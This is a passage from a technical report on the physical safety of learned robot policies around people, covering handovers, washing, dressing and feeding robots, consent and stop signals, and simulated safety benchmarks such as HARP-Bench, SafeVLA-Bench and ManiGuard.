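A comparison method that simply steered the camera towards the object succeeded in 5% to 40% of attempts, depending on the object.

The safety rates look better than they should because they leave out failed grasps. The scissors' 100% rate excludes the 65% of attempts in which the robot failed to take them, when it may have touched someone. If each person held each object once in each of the five positions, there were 20 attempts per object, and the eraser's 84% would mean that about two of 13 successful grasps were unsafe.

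A robot that gives objects could learn from reconstructed scenes to recognise hands and approach them in many different homes. Learning when to let go requires other training data, because photographs don't record forces and the person in them never moves.

### Fine-tuning VLAs to work with people

A VLA that has already learned to handle objects needs fewer new demonstrations. But Xu, Li and colleagues found in *Learning to Assist* (2026) that handling objects is easier to learn than handing them over. They fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 to help people assemble a radio, using 20 to 100 demonstrations. With 20, it made no errors handling the parts, but it needed up to 60 to learn the handovers reliably. They suspect that its earlier training included no work with people.

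Pretraining still helped a great deal. After training on 100 demonstrations of assembling a small chair, the pretrained model π0.5 completed all ten test runs at normal speed. A model that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch on the same demonstrations completed only half the task on average. It succeeded only when the person assembled the parts in one of two orders, although the training data were balanced between them.

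For a robot carrying tea, the study's most important finding is that action chunking can make it hand over the tea too early. Suppose that in a demonstration, the woman raises her hand 9.5 seconds in and the operator starts extending the arm half a second later. With action chunking, the policy learns to predict the next 1.6 seconds of movement from each image. The image at 9 seconds shows her hands in her lap, but the movements paired with it include 0.6 seconds of the arm extending. The policy can therefore learn to extend the arm towards someone who hasn't asked for anything. Xu and colleagues call this "action leakage".

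The test for premature handovers had the robot hold an object beside an idle person for five minutes, eight times for each setting. The robot averaged 0.1 premature handovers per five minutes when it looked again after every 4 steps, and 2.8 when it carried out all 16 planned steps before looking again. Adding more recordings of waiting reduces premature handovers but doesn't eliminate them. Carrying out fewer steps between looks makes the movement jerkier, which is a drawback with a full mug.

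The solution, called steering, works without retraining. A program finds the places where the robot waited during the demonstrations. When the robot is near one of them, the program generates 16 possible plans, favours those that stay close to the waiting point and pulls the chosen plan slightly towards it. With both steps switched on, premature handovers fell to between 0 and 0.1 per five minutes at every chunk length. The robot took 0.40 seconds instead of 0.29 to react to a person who was ready, a delay that hardly matters when handing over a cup of tea.

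Sixteen people aged 19 to 55 then assembled the radio with two versions of the robot, one that looked again after 4 steps and one that used steering and looked again after 12. The 12-step version was faster and needed fewer resets, and 11 people preferred it. But it bumped into people's hands eight times, compared with once for the 4-step version. Each assembly involved ten handovers, so the 12-step version bumped into a hand about once every 20 handovers. Seven of the eight bumps happened away from the waiting points, where steering was inactive, so Xu and colleagues attribute them to the longer chunks. At the speed they used, 12 steps take about 0.8 seconds, during which the robot doesn't respond to a moving hand.

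Nobody was hurt or said the bumps were uncomfortable, but the robot was handing over small parts and tools. A similar bump could spill a full mug, so people's preferences are a poor guide to chunk length. A developer could keep the longer chunks for carrying the mug across the room and switch to short ones near the person, though the study didn't test this.

### What to leave to the control layer

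Training is the best available way to teach a robot to recognise that someone is ready, adapt to an unusual grasp and approach gently. It can also make dangerous movements much rarer, but not rare enough to remove the need for other protection. If 10,000 robots each made ten handovers a day and exceeded the force limit in 0.2% of them, as ContactRL did in simulation, there would be 200 excessive contacts a day. The figures aren't directly comparable, but a PL d protective stop would fail at most 11 times a year across the same fleet. Firm limits on force, speed, energy and braking, and the check on the release, therefore belong in the control layer.

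The division between the policy and the control layer works best if the policy outputs target positions or stiffness settings instead of direct motor commands, as most methods in Zhang and colleagues' survey do. The control layer can then limit the force and keep the arm stable as it follows those targets.

Developers should also switch the safety filter on during at least part of the training, so that the policy learns to complete the task within the limits. However, the policy may then not learn to slow down by itself, because the filter can brake for it. A small penalty each time the filter intervenes would discourage this reliance, but too large a penalty could stop the robot from approaching people at all.

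## Wiping, washing, dressing and feeding

A robot that washes, dresses or feeds someone touches them on purpose, often for minutes, and the contact moves over the body. The person may be in a bed or wheelchair and unable to pull away. During a handover, by contrast, the robot and the person hold the same object for a second or two and need not touch each other.

A robot can't do these tasks from a distance, and the contact limits are far too high to serve as targets. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) sets seven touching, pushing and scrubbing tasks and compares the robot's peak force with Fraunhofer's pain limits, which are 100 newtons for the forearm muscle and 60 for the abdomen. But Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and Application of a Tactile Somatosensory Comfort Model for Scrubbing Tasks*, calculated that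 scrubbing is most comfortable at about 1.7 newtons, roughly 1/35 of the pain limit for the abdomen.

### Holding a steady force on a moving surface

As Zhang and colleagues explain, following a path and controlling force conflict once the robot is touching something, because a position controller keeps pushing towards its target. Force-controlled wiping avoids this by treating each direction differently:

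1. Along the surface, the robot follows a path and turns the tool to keep it flat.
2. At right angles to the surface, the robot moves the tool in or out until the force matches a set value.
3. If the sideways drag exceeds its own limit, the robot presses less, slows down or lifts the tool.
4. If the force rises suddenly, the robot retreats from the surface.

*Force-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Sensorless Force Estimation for Wheeled-Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2026) shows that a learned policy can do the first two steps. Its robot wiped a board while pressing with about 15 newtons, estimating the force instead of measuring it with a sensor. The estimate followed the main trend of the real force, which is good enough for a board. On skin, where the target is under 2 newtons, a small error in the estimate could double the force.

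The fourth step is needed because people move. Suppose a robot is washing a forearm with a force of 1.7 newtons, and its impedance controller holds the tool with a stiffness of 500 N/m. If the arm jerks 2 cm towards the tool, the force increases by 500 × 0.02 = 10 newtons, to almost seven times the intended value. The controller can remove the extra force by moving the tool back 2 cm, but an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers that distance in 0.04 seconds. In that time, a controller that reads its force sensor 1,000 times a second gets about 40 readings, while one that reads it 10 times a second may get none. At a stiffness of 100 N/m, the same jerk adds only 2 newtons, even if the controller doesn't react.

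The threshold for retreating also has to allow for ordinary anatomy. *Variable Impedance Control for Force Tracking in Multi-Mode Robotic Back Massage* describes robots with fixed settings that overshot their target force by up to 5 newtons when they slid from the soft waist onto the bony area beside the spine. If such a robot retreated at 3 newtons above its target, it could stop every time it reached a bone. Raising the threshold would leave the overshoot uncorrected, so a controller that adapts to tissue stiffness is the better solution.

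### Wiping a table beside someone

When a robot wipes a table, any contact with the person is an accident, so the usual methods of keeping a distance apply again. The arm sweeps across the table at about the height of a seated person's chest and can knock a hot drink into their lap. The cloth can trap a hand against the tabletop. Cleaning fluid can splash into someone's eyes, stay on a surface they eat from or make the floor slippery. Pagliarani and colleagues say that chemical hazards need their own criteria, as do heat and sharp objects.

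Force control adds a hazard at the edge of the table. If the cloth slips off, the controller no longer measures any resistance and pushes the arm down to restore it. With the 5.5 kg effective mass used earlier, a push of 15 newtons would accelerate the arm to about 0.7 metres per second over 10 cm if nothing slowed it. That is faster than the 0.44 metres per second calculated for a hand on an armrest, and the person's thighs may be just below. The robot therefore has to switch off force control as soon as it loses contact.

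*Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) tested a related safeguard on a real arm wiping a table. When someone pushed the arm out of its workspace, the force controller switched off immediately and could resume after the person let go. In a home, the robot should also check that no hand is under the cloth before it presses down again. Two simpler precautions are to spray the cloth instead of the table and to wipe when nobody is sitting there.

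### Washing

To find a comfortable way to scrub, Xu and colleagues had volunteers try a rotating nylon brush at 64 combinations of speed and pressure and rate what they felt on a scale from no sensation to severe pain. The researchers fitted a model to these ratings, which gave an optimum of 1.68 newtons and 36 millimetres per second. They then checked this optimum with 20 people by monitoring signs such as heart rate variability. A sponge or a bristle of another material may need a different force.

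Their model also shows why pressing gently isn't enough to protect the skin. It assumes that drag increases with pressing force to the power of 0.7, so halving the force reduces drag by only 38%. Drag pulls the skin sideways, which can separate its layers and cause a skin tear. Older people with thin skin are especially vulnerable, and the published contact limits don't cover them. A washing robot should therefore measure drag separately from pressing force, keep the skin wet while wiping, and pat it dry instead of rubbing.

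A robot's arm can also press on parts of the body that it isn't washing. If it reaches across someone in bed to wipe their far arm, its forearm may rest on their stomach, and lifting the forearm may push the robot's elbow into their shoulder. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by ranking the body parts. The controller first relieves pressure on the top-ranked part, then uses any remaining freedom of movement to relieve the next. When the person complains, for example by saying "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot retracts, tests new rankings on a simulated copy of the scene and then resumes.

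Eight people without visible mobility limitations compared this system with one that reordered the list whenever a force exceeded its limit. Seven preferred the new system, and they rated it higher for safety, comfort and performance. One participant said that both systems got stuck at first. In simulated bed baths, the new system exceeded the comfort limits significantly less often than the alternatives.

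The system sets its initial comfort limits with this formula:

f_max = 0.7 × f_pain × S

Here f_pain is the Fraunhofer pain limit for the body part, and S is how often people in a survey accepted touch there, relative to the most accepted part. If people accepted touch on the abdomen half as often as on the most accepted part, the limit would be 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 newtons. This is a convenient starting point, but it treats reluctance to be touched as sensitivity to force. Someone who doesn't want a robot to touch their stomach won't want a gentle touch either. The ranking also can't guarantee that every limit is met, because the robot may not reduce the force on a part near the bottom, so it still needs a firm cap on force.

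Nurses and carers deal with a person's movement partly by using both hands. For *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) made 128 recordings of three clinicians washing six people while wearing gloves with 65 pressure sensors each. In one recording, the clinician steadies the person's shoulder with one hand while wiping up the back with the other, which a one-armed robot can't do. When the researchers replayed the recorded movements on a robot washing a mannequin, the robot often lost contact or pressed too hard because the mannequin's shape differed slightly from the computer model. They then added pressure sensors to the robot's hand so that it could correct its distance from the body as it wiped.

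A robot that washes someone also has to rinse and dry them, because leftover soap or water can irritate the skin. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that does all three. It finds wet skin with a thermal camera, but its training images used water at about 20 °C, much cooler than skin, so it might have more trouble detecting comfortably warm water. The springs and soft sponges in its tool give way before any software can react. One of the study's 12 participants had severe mobility limitations due to multiple sclerosis, and the robot cleaned that person's forearm on its own.

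### Dressing

Clothing hides the arm the robot is dressing. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, tested a policy that uses force as well as vision to work out what is happening inside the sleeve. A robot arm pulled long, narrow sleeves onto 12 people aged 21 to 39 while they waved, scratched their heads, used a phone or moved as they liked.

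Several of the same researchers had published the force-constrained visual policy in 2024. In that system, one network proposed movements from camera images, and another discarded those it predicted would pull too hard. The system assumed the person's arm stayed still, and its predictions became less useful when the arm moved. Hao and colleagues instead fed force readings into the policy itself. They first trained it in simulation on motionless arms, then refined it with 192 recorded attempts to dress eight people who were moving.

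The 12 participants did 264 trials, including 168 with the new policy. On average, the new policy covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. Participants typically agreed that its force was appropriate and the process comfortable, while the median ratings for the two older policies were 4 or 5 out of 7.

The policy did worst when people lowered their arms, where it covered only 40% of the upper arm. The sleeve then hid almost the whole arm from the single camera, and some people pulled the garment and the gripper down with their arms. In one trial, the sleeve caught under the elbow. In another, the robot turned inwards before the sleeve had reached the elbow, then got stuck in front of the person's body.

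The robot stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons or if it made no progress for more than ten steps. In the recordings used for training, 95% of the forces were below about 8 newtons. The penalty for force stopped increasing at that level, so a pull of 17 newtons was penalized no more than one of 8. The 18-newton stop was therefore essential. That limit may still be too high for frail skin, especially if a tight cuff concentrates the pull on a thumb or an elbow.

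If the robot only stops when the clothing snags, it can leave the fabric stretched tightly around the person's arm. After stopping, it should move back the way it came until the force drops, then ask the person to straighten their arm or call a carer. Hao and colleagues' policy took about a second for each step, so a faster controller would have to respond to snags.

Having healthy volunteers make large arm movements is a reasonable first test of how a robot handles tremor and spasm, but a volunteer can stop moving when a sleeve catches, while someone with spasticity may be unable to unbend their elbow. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that pauses at the wrist, elbow and shoulder, and whenever it detects a hazard. These pauses would give a person's muscles time to relax, although only two people, both healthy, tried the system.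 More recent work, such as *Wearing A Coat* (2026), uses two robot arms.

### Feeding

In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested a feeding robot in the homes of two people who can't feed themselves. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take food from the fork. The other has a spinal cord injury and can barely move their head, so the robot puts the food inside their mouth. Both are co-authors of the paper and helped design the system, so they knew it much better than most users would.

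Over six meals, the robot delivered 70 of 76 bites and 15 of 16 drinks. The researchers intervened 18 times, mostly because of network problems and a damaged marker on the mug. Both users gave the system average ratings of at least 4 out of 5 for usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment, and said it gave them more control than their human carers did. These results don't show how hard the fork pressed on anyone's lips, teeth or tongue. *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head* (2025) measured contact forces on a simulated head for different ways of moving the spoon.

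A spasm is most dangerous when the fork is in the mouth. Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues* describes an earlier system that tracks the mouth continuously, because some people have spasms as the utensil approaches or after it is inside. FEAST also tracks the mouth this way when feeding inside it, and uses a compliant arm. Its fork holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, releasing the fork from the robot. This limits the force well, but if it snaps, someone who can't use their hands is left with a loose fork in their mouth and needs a carer to remove it.

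Choking is harder to guard against. FEAST detects a bite from the force on the fork, which shows that the food has left the fork but not that the person has swallowed it. Unless the user intervenes, the robot by default starts fetching the next bite after ten seconds, then waits for the person to open their mouth. A choking person may also have their mouth open and can't say "stop". A feeding robot should withdraw if the person coughs or stops responding, and someone who can help with choking should be nearby during meals.

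Users can also ask for changes that weaken the protections. One user asked the robot to feed them as fast as it could, skip the confirmation screens and bring everything as close to their mouth as possible. FEAST uses a language model to turn such requests into settings, then checks that each setting is within a permitted range. The researchers had to reduce the minimum distance from the mouth from 7 to 6 cm because the user couldn't reach the food otherwise. The change was sensible, but it shows that a limit that is safe for one person can make the robot useless for another.

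### Consent and stop signals

The robot has to confirm that the person consents to being touched before it starts, and keep checking as it works. China's planned ethics standard would require confirmation before intimate contact, but a person can agree to a wash and change their mind halfway through. The robot should ask again before it moves to a more private part of the body, after a long pause, and when a different person takes over the controls.

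Madan and colleagues' survey for *PrioriTouch* can help designers decide which parts of the body a robot should ask to touch. It covered 98 people aged 32 to 77, many of whom had disabilities or limited mobility. For practical help, they were most willing to let a robot touch their arms, hands and back, and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals. The robot still needs each person's consent, especially since a full wash includes the parts that people were least willing to have touched. It also needs permission to use cameras. The bathing robot in *Research on target localization and adaptive scrubbing of intelligent bathing assistance system* encrypts its images and processes them on the robot instead of sending them to the cloud.

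Good force control can lead a robot to continue when a person wants it to stop. If someone pulls their arm away from a washing robot, the force drops, and the controller follows the arm to restore it. Hao and colleagues trained their dressing policy to continue despite "non-cooperative" movements, which is helpful when someone scratches an itch but wrong when they are trying to get out of the sleeve. The robot needs a separate rule for when a person tries to pull away. For example, it could stop following after a few centimetres, lift the tool and ask whether to continue.

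People who can't use their hands or speak need other ways to answer the robot. One FEAST user controlled the robot's web page with a tracker that followed a reflective dot on their nose. Users could also teach the robot new head gestures by recording a few examples. The person with the nose tracker replaced the usual open-mouth signal with a long, continuous one, so that talking to a friend wouldn't make the robot bring the fork. *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate when someone is ready for a bite.

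All of these signals can fail. When the other FEAST user leaned forward to drink, the robot mistook the movement for a nod that meant "finished" and left too soon. The user with the nose tracker couldn't look at the screen to see what the robot was waiting for while a wiper was at their mouth, and suggested putting a small display on the gripper. *Mirror Skin* (2025) explores a similar idea, using the robot's surface to show where it intends to touch.

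Because mistakes are inevitable, it should be much easier to stop the robot than to start it. A false start means touching someone against their will, which is worse than losing a few seconds to a false stop. The robot should start only after a deliberate signal that the person rarely makes by accident, never because the person stayed silent, and it should stop at any plausible sign of refusal. At a social meal, one FEAST user had set the automatic timer to 100 seconds and still kept watching the countdown to be ready for the next bite.

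A spasm can hold down a switch that the person has to keep pressing, so this kind of switch is less safe than it seems. Industrial robots often use a three-position switch, which stops the machine if the operator lets go or squeezes too hard. A version pressed with the cheek or foot could work for some people, though holding it through a whole wash would be tiring.

What the robot should do when it stops depends on the task. The responses below are judgements based on the hazards in this section.

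| What happens | Response to avoid | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| An arm jerks towards the washing tool | Holding the tool in place | Give way, then lift the tool |
| An arm pulls away from the tool | Following it to restore the force | Stop, lift the tool and ask |
| A sleeve catches | Pulling harder, or freezing with the fabric tight | Move back until the fabric is loose |
| The jaw clamps on a fork | Pulling the fork out or locking the arm | Let the arm go soft, wait and call for help |
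| The person coughs while eating | Offering the next bite | Withdraw and alert a carer |

Consent is hardest to judge when a person has dementia, because they may not understand the question or remember their answer. A relative or carer may be able to agree to the care plan, but the robot should still stop if the person stiffens, cries out or pushes it away. It should also stop, and leave the task to a human carer, if it can't tell whether the person is refusing.

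## Testing in simulation and the failures it shows

Developers have to test a policy many times to find out what it does when someone snatches at a full mug, and they can't do that with people. In simulation, a policy can fail thousands of times, and developers can compare policies in exactly the same situations. Research groups published at least seven of these simulated tests, called benchmarks, in 2026.

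### What a simulated test needs

Most robot benchmarks contain a robot and some objects, and check whether the objects end up in the right place. A handover test also needs a moving person. Simulators usually represent the person with an avatar, an animated figure that plays back recorded human movements.

The avatar should react to the robot during the run. If the avatar always reaches for the mug after four seconds, a policy can pass the test by learning the timing. A better program waits until the robot's gripper is close to the mug, then makes the avatar reach, draw back or pick up the mug.

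The simulator also has to calculate contact forces, such as how firmly the robot's fingers grip the mug and how hard the arm hits someone. Ideally, it would also calculate where the tea goes if it spills.

The program then has to score safety separately from success. Suppose one robot delivers the mug in all ten runs but hits the woman's arm in three of them. Another robot fails to pick up the mug in three runs and delivers it safely in the other seven. The first robot scores 100% if only deliveries count. If hits count as failures, both robots score 70%, and the score doesn't show that only the first robot hit her.

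### HARP-Bench

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 37 tabletop tasks by what the person is doing. The last column gives the results for π0, the most successful learned policy tested.

| Person's activity | Tasks | What the robot has to do | Example | π0 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 7 | Work out the goal from the person's behaviour | The person drinks from a cup, so the robot pours more water | 16% |
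| Contribution | 10 | Do only what the person has left undone | The person puts one shoe in a box and the robot adds the other | 16% |
| Interruption | 10 | Wait, then carry on | The person picks up the bowl that the robot was about to stack | 9% |
| Co-presence | 10 | Do its own job without touching the person | The person works on something else at the same table | 31% |

The team tested two imitation-learning methods, ACT and Diffusion Policy, and two vision-language-action models, π0 and SmolVLA. They trained each policy on 300 demonstrations per task, then ran it 100 times per task. Any collision with the avatar made the run a failure. As safety measures, the team also reported how often the robot hit the avatar, how close it came on average, and how much of the time it spent within 10 cm.

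To check that the tasks were possible, Zhou and colleagues wrote a conventional program and gave it the exact position of everything and what the avatar was doing. They also ran a version that received the objects' positions but no information about the avatar.

| Policy | Success | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance | Time within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with full information | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
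| Program without information about the person | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

In the task closest to the tea run, the robot picks up a requested object from the table and delivers it to the person's hand. The program with full information succeeded every time, while the four learned policies failed all 400 of their combined attempts. The learned policies also scored zero on taking a kitchen knife from someone, although three of them poured water successfully in 59% to 70% of runs.

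π0 succeeded most often but hit the avatar about twice as often as ACT, which had the best results of the four on all three safety measures. A company that chose its policy by success rate alone would therefore pick one of the more dangerous ones. However, ACT may look safer partly because it did less.

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the failures by main cause. Between 60% and 66% were problems with handling objects or recovering after the person changed something, and 22% to 27% were collisions. The rest were clear misreadings of intent, such as choosing the wrong object. The range for collisions doesn't fit ACT. It failed in 90% of runs but hit the avatar in only 10%, so collisions can explain at most about 11% of its failures.

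The breakdown probably understates how often policies misinterpret what people want, because a policy that drops the object early never has to infer what the person wants. The largest category also combines ordinary handling errors with failures that the person's actions triggered.

Another comparison better separates the policy's own failures from those caused by a person's presence. ACT succeeded 42% of the time when it was trained and tested on tasks with nobody present. Its success rate fell to 10% on the same tasks with an active person, and training on demonstrations that included the person raised it to 15%. The policy already failed more than half the time with nobody present, but the person's presence caused most of the additional failures.

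### The gap between success and safety

Robot developers mostly compare their models on benchmarks that score only task success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety scores to two of these, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO's tabletop runs but broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs were unsafe.

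SafeVLA-Bench also measures how badly a robot breaks a limit:

d = min(1, excess / Δ)

The excess is how far the worst reading went past the limit, and Δ is the gap between the limit and the level the researchers treat as severe. For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. On the kitchen tasks, π0 had the smallest share of unsafe successes but the highest average severity.

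The tilt limit for a held object is 15 degrees, which is slightly too lax for the woman's tea. In a mug 8 cm wide, filled to 1 cm below the rim, the tea reaches the rim at about 14 degrees.

A policy can also score well on safety by doing nothing. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, correct for this by counting separately the runs in which the robot never touches a relevant object. The overall violation rate is then a product:

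violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate in those runs

Before training on the benchmark's demonstrations, the model π0.5 touched something in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. After training, it touched something in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all runs. The overall violation rate hardly changed, although the model had become much safer in runs with contact. For π0, the overall rate rose from 17% to 24%, while the rate in runs with contact fell.

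ManiGuard's rules also cover the order of actions, such as putting the lid on a container before carrying it. The trained policies broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded when the danger arose. About 71% of successful runs were unsafe. The figure was 87% when the hazard was present at the start, 51% when it arose during the movement, and 84% when it came from how the robot left things. The simulation keeps running for five seconds after the robot reaches its goal to catch delayed accidents, such as a mug falling after the robot sets it on the edge of a side table.

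*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage from heat and liquids to simulated testing. Each object starts with a health score of 100 and loses points when force, temperature or wetness exceeds what it can tolerate. NVIDIA's GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damaging anything in only 4% of runs.

None of these four benchmarks contains any people. "Unsafe" usually means that the robot knocked over a bottle, slammed a door or pushed an object too hard, so a 71% rate of unsafe success doesn't mean that 71% of handovers would injure someone. The percentages also can't be compared across benchmarks, because each team chose its own tasks and limits. In all four, a high success rate was poor evidence of safety. In Fan and colleagues' tests, for example, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of nine policies on the kitchen tasks, at 82%,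 but ranked only sixth for safety, with 50% of its runs free of violations.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of tasks in which the robot has to work around a human hand holding something in mid-air. The best of eight policies, π0.5, completed these tasks without breaking a safety limit in 51% to 59% of runs.

### Five kinds of failure

The seven benchmarks use different names for failures, but most fit into five kinds. This grouping is a judgement, and a single run can fail in several of these ways.

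In some failures, the robot **misreads the person's intent** and competently does something nobody wanted. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which a person points at something or demonstrates what to do. The best models succeeded in 53% of these. Cui and colleagues saw policies take a firm, collision-free hold of the wrong object when several looked alike, as two pill bottles might at home.

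**Continuing after the scene changes.** In HRIBench's "intruder" tasks, a person disrupts the robot's work. All three models succeeded only 10% of the time, even though they performed the steps in the correct order in every run. They apparently kept following a plan that no longer applied. With ten test runs per task, 10% is probably only three successes per model, so the figure is imprecise. HARP-Bench had a similar result: the program without information about the person almost never completed an interruption task.

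**Unsafe shortcuts.** The direct route to the goal is often dangerous. In one SafeStage task, the robot has to move a coffee can with a bottle resting on top of it onto a plate. A policy that just moves the can reaches the goal but drops the bottle. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards policies for copying movements or reaching the goal but does not penalize unsafe routes.

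Some shortcuts may result from how the test is designed. When robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter in RoboCasa-365, every successful run by every policy broke a limit. Either the task can hardly be done without forceful contact or the limit is too strict.

**Poor recovery.** The robot detects that something has gone wrong, or at least stops making progress, but can't recover. Cui and colleagues describe policies that halted or swung back and forth until time ran out, without hitting anything. That is harmless in a simulation, but if a robot freezes while holding a hot mug in front of someone, that person has to deal with it. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. On a ManiGuard task with a cabinet, π0.5 almost never finished safely, whether it had learned from 8 demonstrations per task or 40. Peng and colleagues suggest recording near-failures and recoveries instead.

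**Obeying an unsafe instruction.** LIBERO-Safety also tests whether models refuse dangerous requests. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful requests, 40% of those that would cause an accident for physical reasons, and 20% of those whose danger depended on subtle details of the scene. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. Both models judged a still picture and a written request without controlling a robot, so the results show only whether they recognise danger, and a separate policy could still carry out a request they refused.

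Adding warnings to a policy's instructions doesn't reliably make it safer either. In SafeStage, adding "complete the task safely" made almost no difference. When the instruction described the specific hazard, the success rate fell from 34% to 22%, and the rate of safe success fell from 10% to 6%.

The table applies the five kinds to the armchair example and considers whether the control layer described earlier would help.

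| Failure | With the tea | Would the control layer stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent | She reaches for her glasses and the robot hands her the mug | No, because a slow, gentle approach breaks no limit |
| Continuing after a change | She draws her hand back and the robot keeps coming | Partly: it can slow the arm, but the robot may still offer the tea |
| Unsafe shortcut | The robot carries the mug over her lap to save time | Only if an engineer has set a limit on where hot drinks may go |
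| Poor recovery | The mug slips and the robot freezes with its arm out | It can hold the arm still, but somebody has to take the mug |
| Unsafe instruction | A child asks for the tea and the robot brings it | No, unless a separate program checks who is asking and for what |

Limits on force and speed help least when the robot misunderstands a person. Those failures need separate checks, such as having the robot ask whether the person is ready to take the object.

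### Which models the benchmarks tested

HARP-Bench's score of zero for delivering an object is weak evidence about the best models now available. The strongest policy it tested, π0, dates from 2024, and its developer, Physical Intelligence, released the more capable π0.5 in 2025. Other benchmarks have tested newer, publicly released models.

| Benchmark | People in the scene | Most recent models tested |
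|---|---|---|
| HARP-Bench (Zhou and colleagues) | Whole avatars | π0, SmolVLA |
| HRIBench (Liu and colleagues) | Whole avatars | π0.5, GR00T N1.5 |
| LIBERO-Safety (Cui and colleagues) | Hands and simple stand-ins for people | π0.5, GR00T N1.6 |
| ManiGuard (Peng and colleagues) | None | π0.5, GR00T N1.6 |
| SafeStage (Luo and colleagues) | None | π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero, Cosmos3 |
| SafeVLA-Bench (Fan and colleagues) | None | GR00T N1.7, MolmoAct2, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
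| OopsieVerse (Balaji and colleagues) | None | π0, GR00T |

The newer models do better around people, though not well enough to rely on. On HRIBench's collaboration tasks, which include handovers, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 50% of the time and π0.5 46%. On LIBERO-Safety's tasks of working with a person, π0.5 scored 83% to 89%. In the radio-assembly study described earlier, π0.5 also learned to hand parts to real people reliably from at most 60 demonstrations. The zero therefore seems to reflect older models trained on 300 demonstrations per task, rather than a limit on what learned policies can do.

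Newer models still show a gap between success and safety, however. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 94% of LIBERO runs but was unsafe in 28%, a worse safety record than the older GR00T N1.6. The most recent models have also been tested the least around people, because the benchmarks that cover these models have no avatars. A company can't assume that any of these figures apply to a policy it trains itself.

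### What simulation can prove

Simulation is better at showing that a policy is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. If a robot often hits an avatar that follows a recorded path, there is little reason to trust it near a person who might change her mind. Even a robot that never hits the avatar may hit a person at home, where collisions are harder to avoid.

The main reason is that the avatars, like the recorded hand movements used in training, don't adapt to the robot. HARP-Bench starts an interruption when the robot's gripper is in the right place, but the avatar then follows its script. LIBERO-Safety's moving hands travel in a straight line or a circle. A real person may save a clumsy handover by moving a hand under the mug, so a simulated test can underestimate how often real handovers succeed.

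Simulation also models the physics of a shared grip crudely. In HARP-Bench, the program attaches an object to the avatar's hand at a chosen moment in the animation, so the avatar's fingers never have to take its weight. This test can't show whether the robot would let go too early. The ergoCub team examined that problem using recordings of real pulls. HARP-Bench's collision measure also doesn't distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

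Simulators that do calculate force can miss the peak of an impact. SafeStage's simulator updates 120 times a second, or about once every 8 milliseconds. In the earlier spring model, the force on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, between two updates. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts, and that the forces it reports are partly a product of the software. This matters because most violations of their force limits were very brief, with a median of a single control step on LIBERO.

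HARP-Bench's 10 cm threshold is also a convention. Zhou and colleagues say that it doesn't come from a standard or depend on speed. The separation distance calculated earlier for a moving arm was about 77 cm. Under the 10 cm threshold, a fast arm passing 15 cm from someone's face would not count as too close, but a slow, careful delivery would, because the robot has to come within 10 cm of a person to put something in their hand.

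ManiGuard offers the most direct check on whether simulated results carry over to a real robot. Peng and colleagues ran three policies on a real Franka arm and in simulation, with 30 runs in each of 12 matched conditions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for safety violations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The same kinds of accident happened on the real robot, such as knocking an object over while opening a drawer, but the simulation didn't predict how often.

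This is a strong reason not to use a simulated violation rate as an estimate of the real one, but it isn't conclusive. The study covered only two groups of tasks, and the real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately. Safety was also judged differently, by a person on the real robot and by software in the simulation.

Training in simulation has had more encouraging results. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on all the demonstrations that operators recorded without being warned of damage, and another only on demonstrations in which nothing was badly damaged. Each policy ran 20 times on a real arm, shelving a cereal box beside fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. The first behaved unsafely in 75% of runs and the second in 15%, and their success rates were about the same. Liu and colleagues found that adding simulated data to 20 real demonstrations per task raised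 a real robot's average success rate on three tasks from 10% to 43%.

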